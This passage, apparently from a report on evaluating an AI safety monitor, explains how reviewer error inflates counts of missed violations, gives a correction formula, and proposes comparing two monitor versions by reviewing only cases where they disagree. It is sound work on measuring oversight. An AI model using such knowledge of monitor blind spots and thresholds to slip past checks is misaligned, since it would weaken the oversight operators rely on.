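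Reviewers' own mistakes are a further problem. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of items break the rules and reviewers wrongly condemn 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations will be false. In the sample of 2,600 unflagged cases, an error rate of just 0.5% would add about 13 false misses to the ten real ones. If operators know how often reviewers wrongly call a case bad (f) and how often they recognise a bad one (r), they can correct the estimate:

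true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

If there are 23 apparent misses in 2,600 cases, f is 0.5% and r is 100%, the corrected share is 0.39%, which is close to the true share. But a small error in f would change the result considerably, so reviewers should examine apparent misses a second time.

Operators can avoid much of this work by running both versions of the monitor on the same live cases and having people review only those where the versions disagree. Cases where they agree don't affect the difference in catches. If the note only raised the threshold, it would remove 1,400 of the 1,723 flags, and 68 of those removed flags would be on bad cases. Reviewers would need to read about 200 cases instead of 2,600 to find ten lost catches.

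The operators would then raise the cutoff of the version without a note until both versions flagged 323 cases. They would have reviewers read the cases that only one version still flagged, without telling them which version it was. If the version with the note had flagged clearly more of the bad cases, it would be discriminating better.
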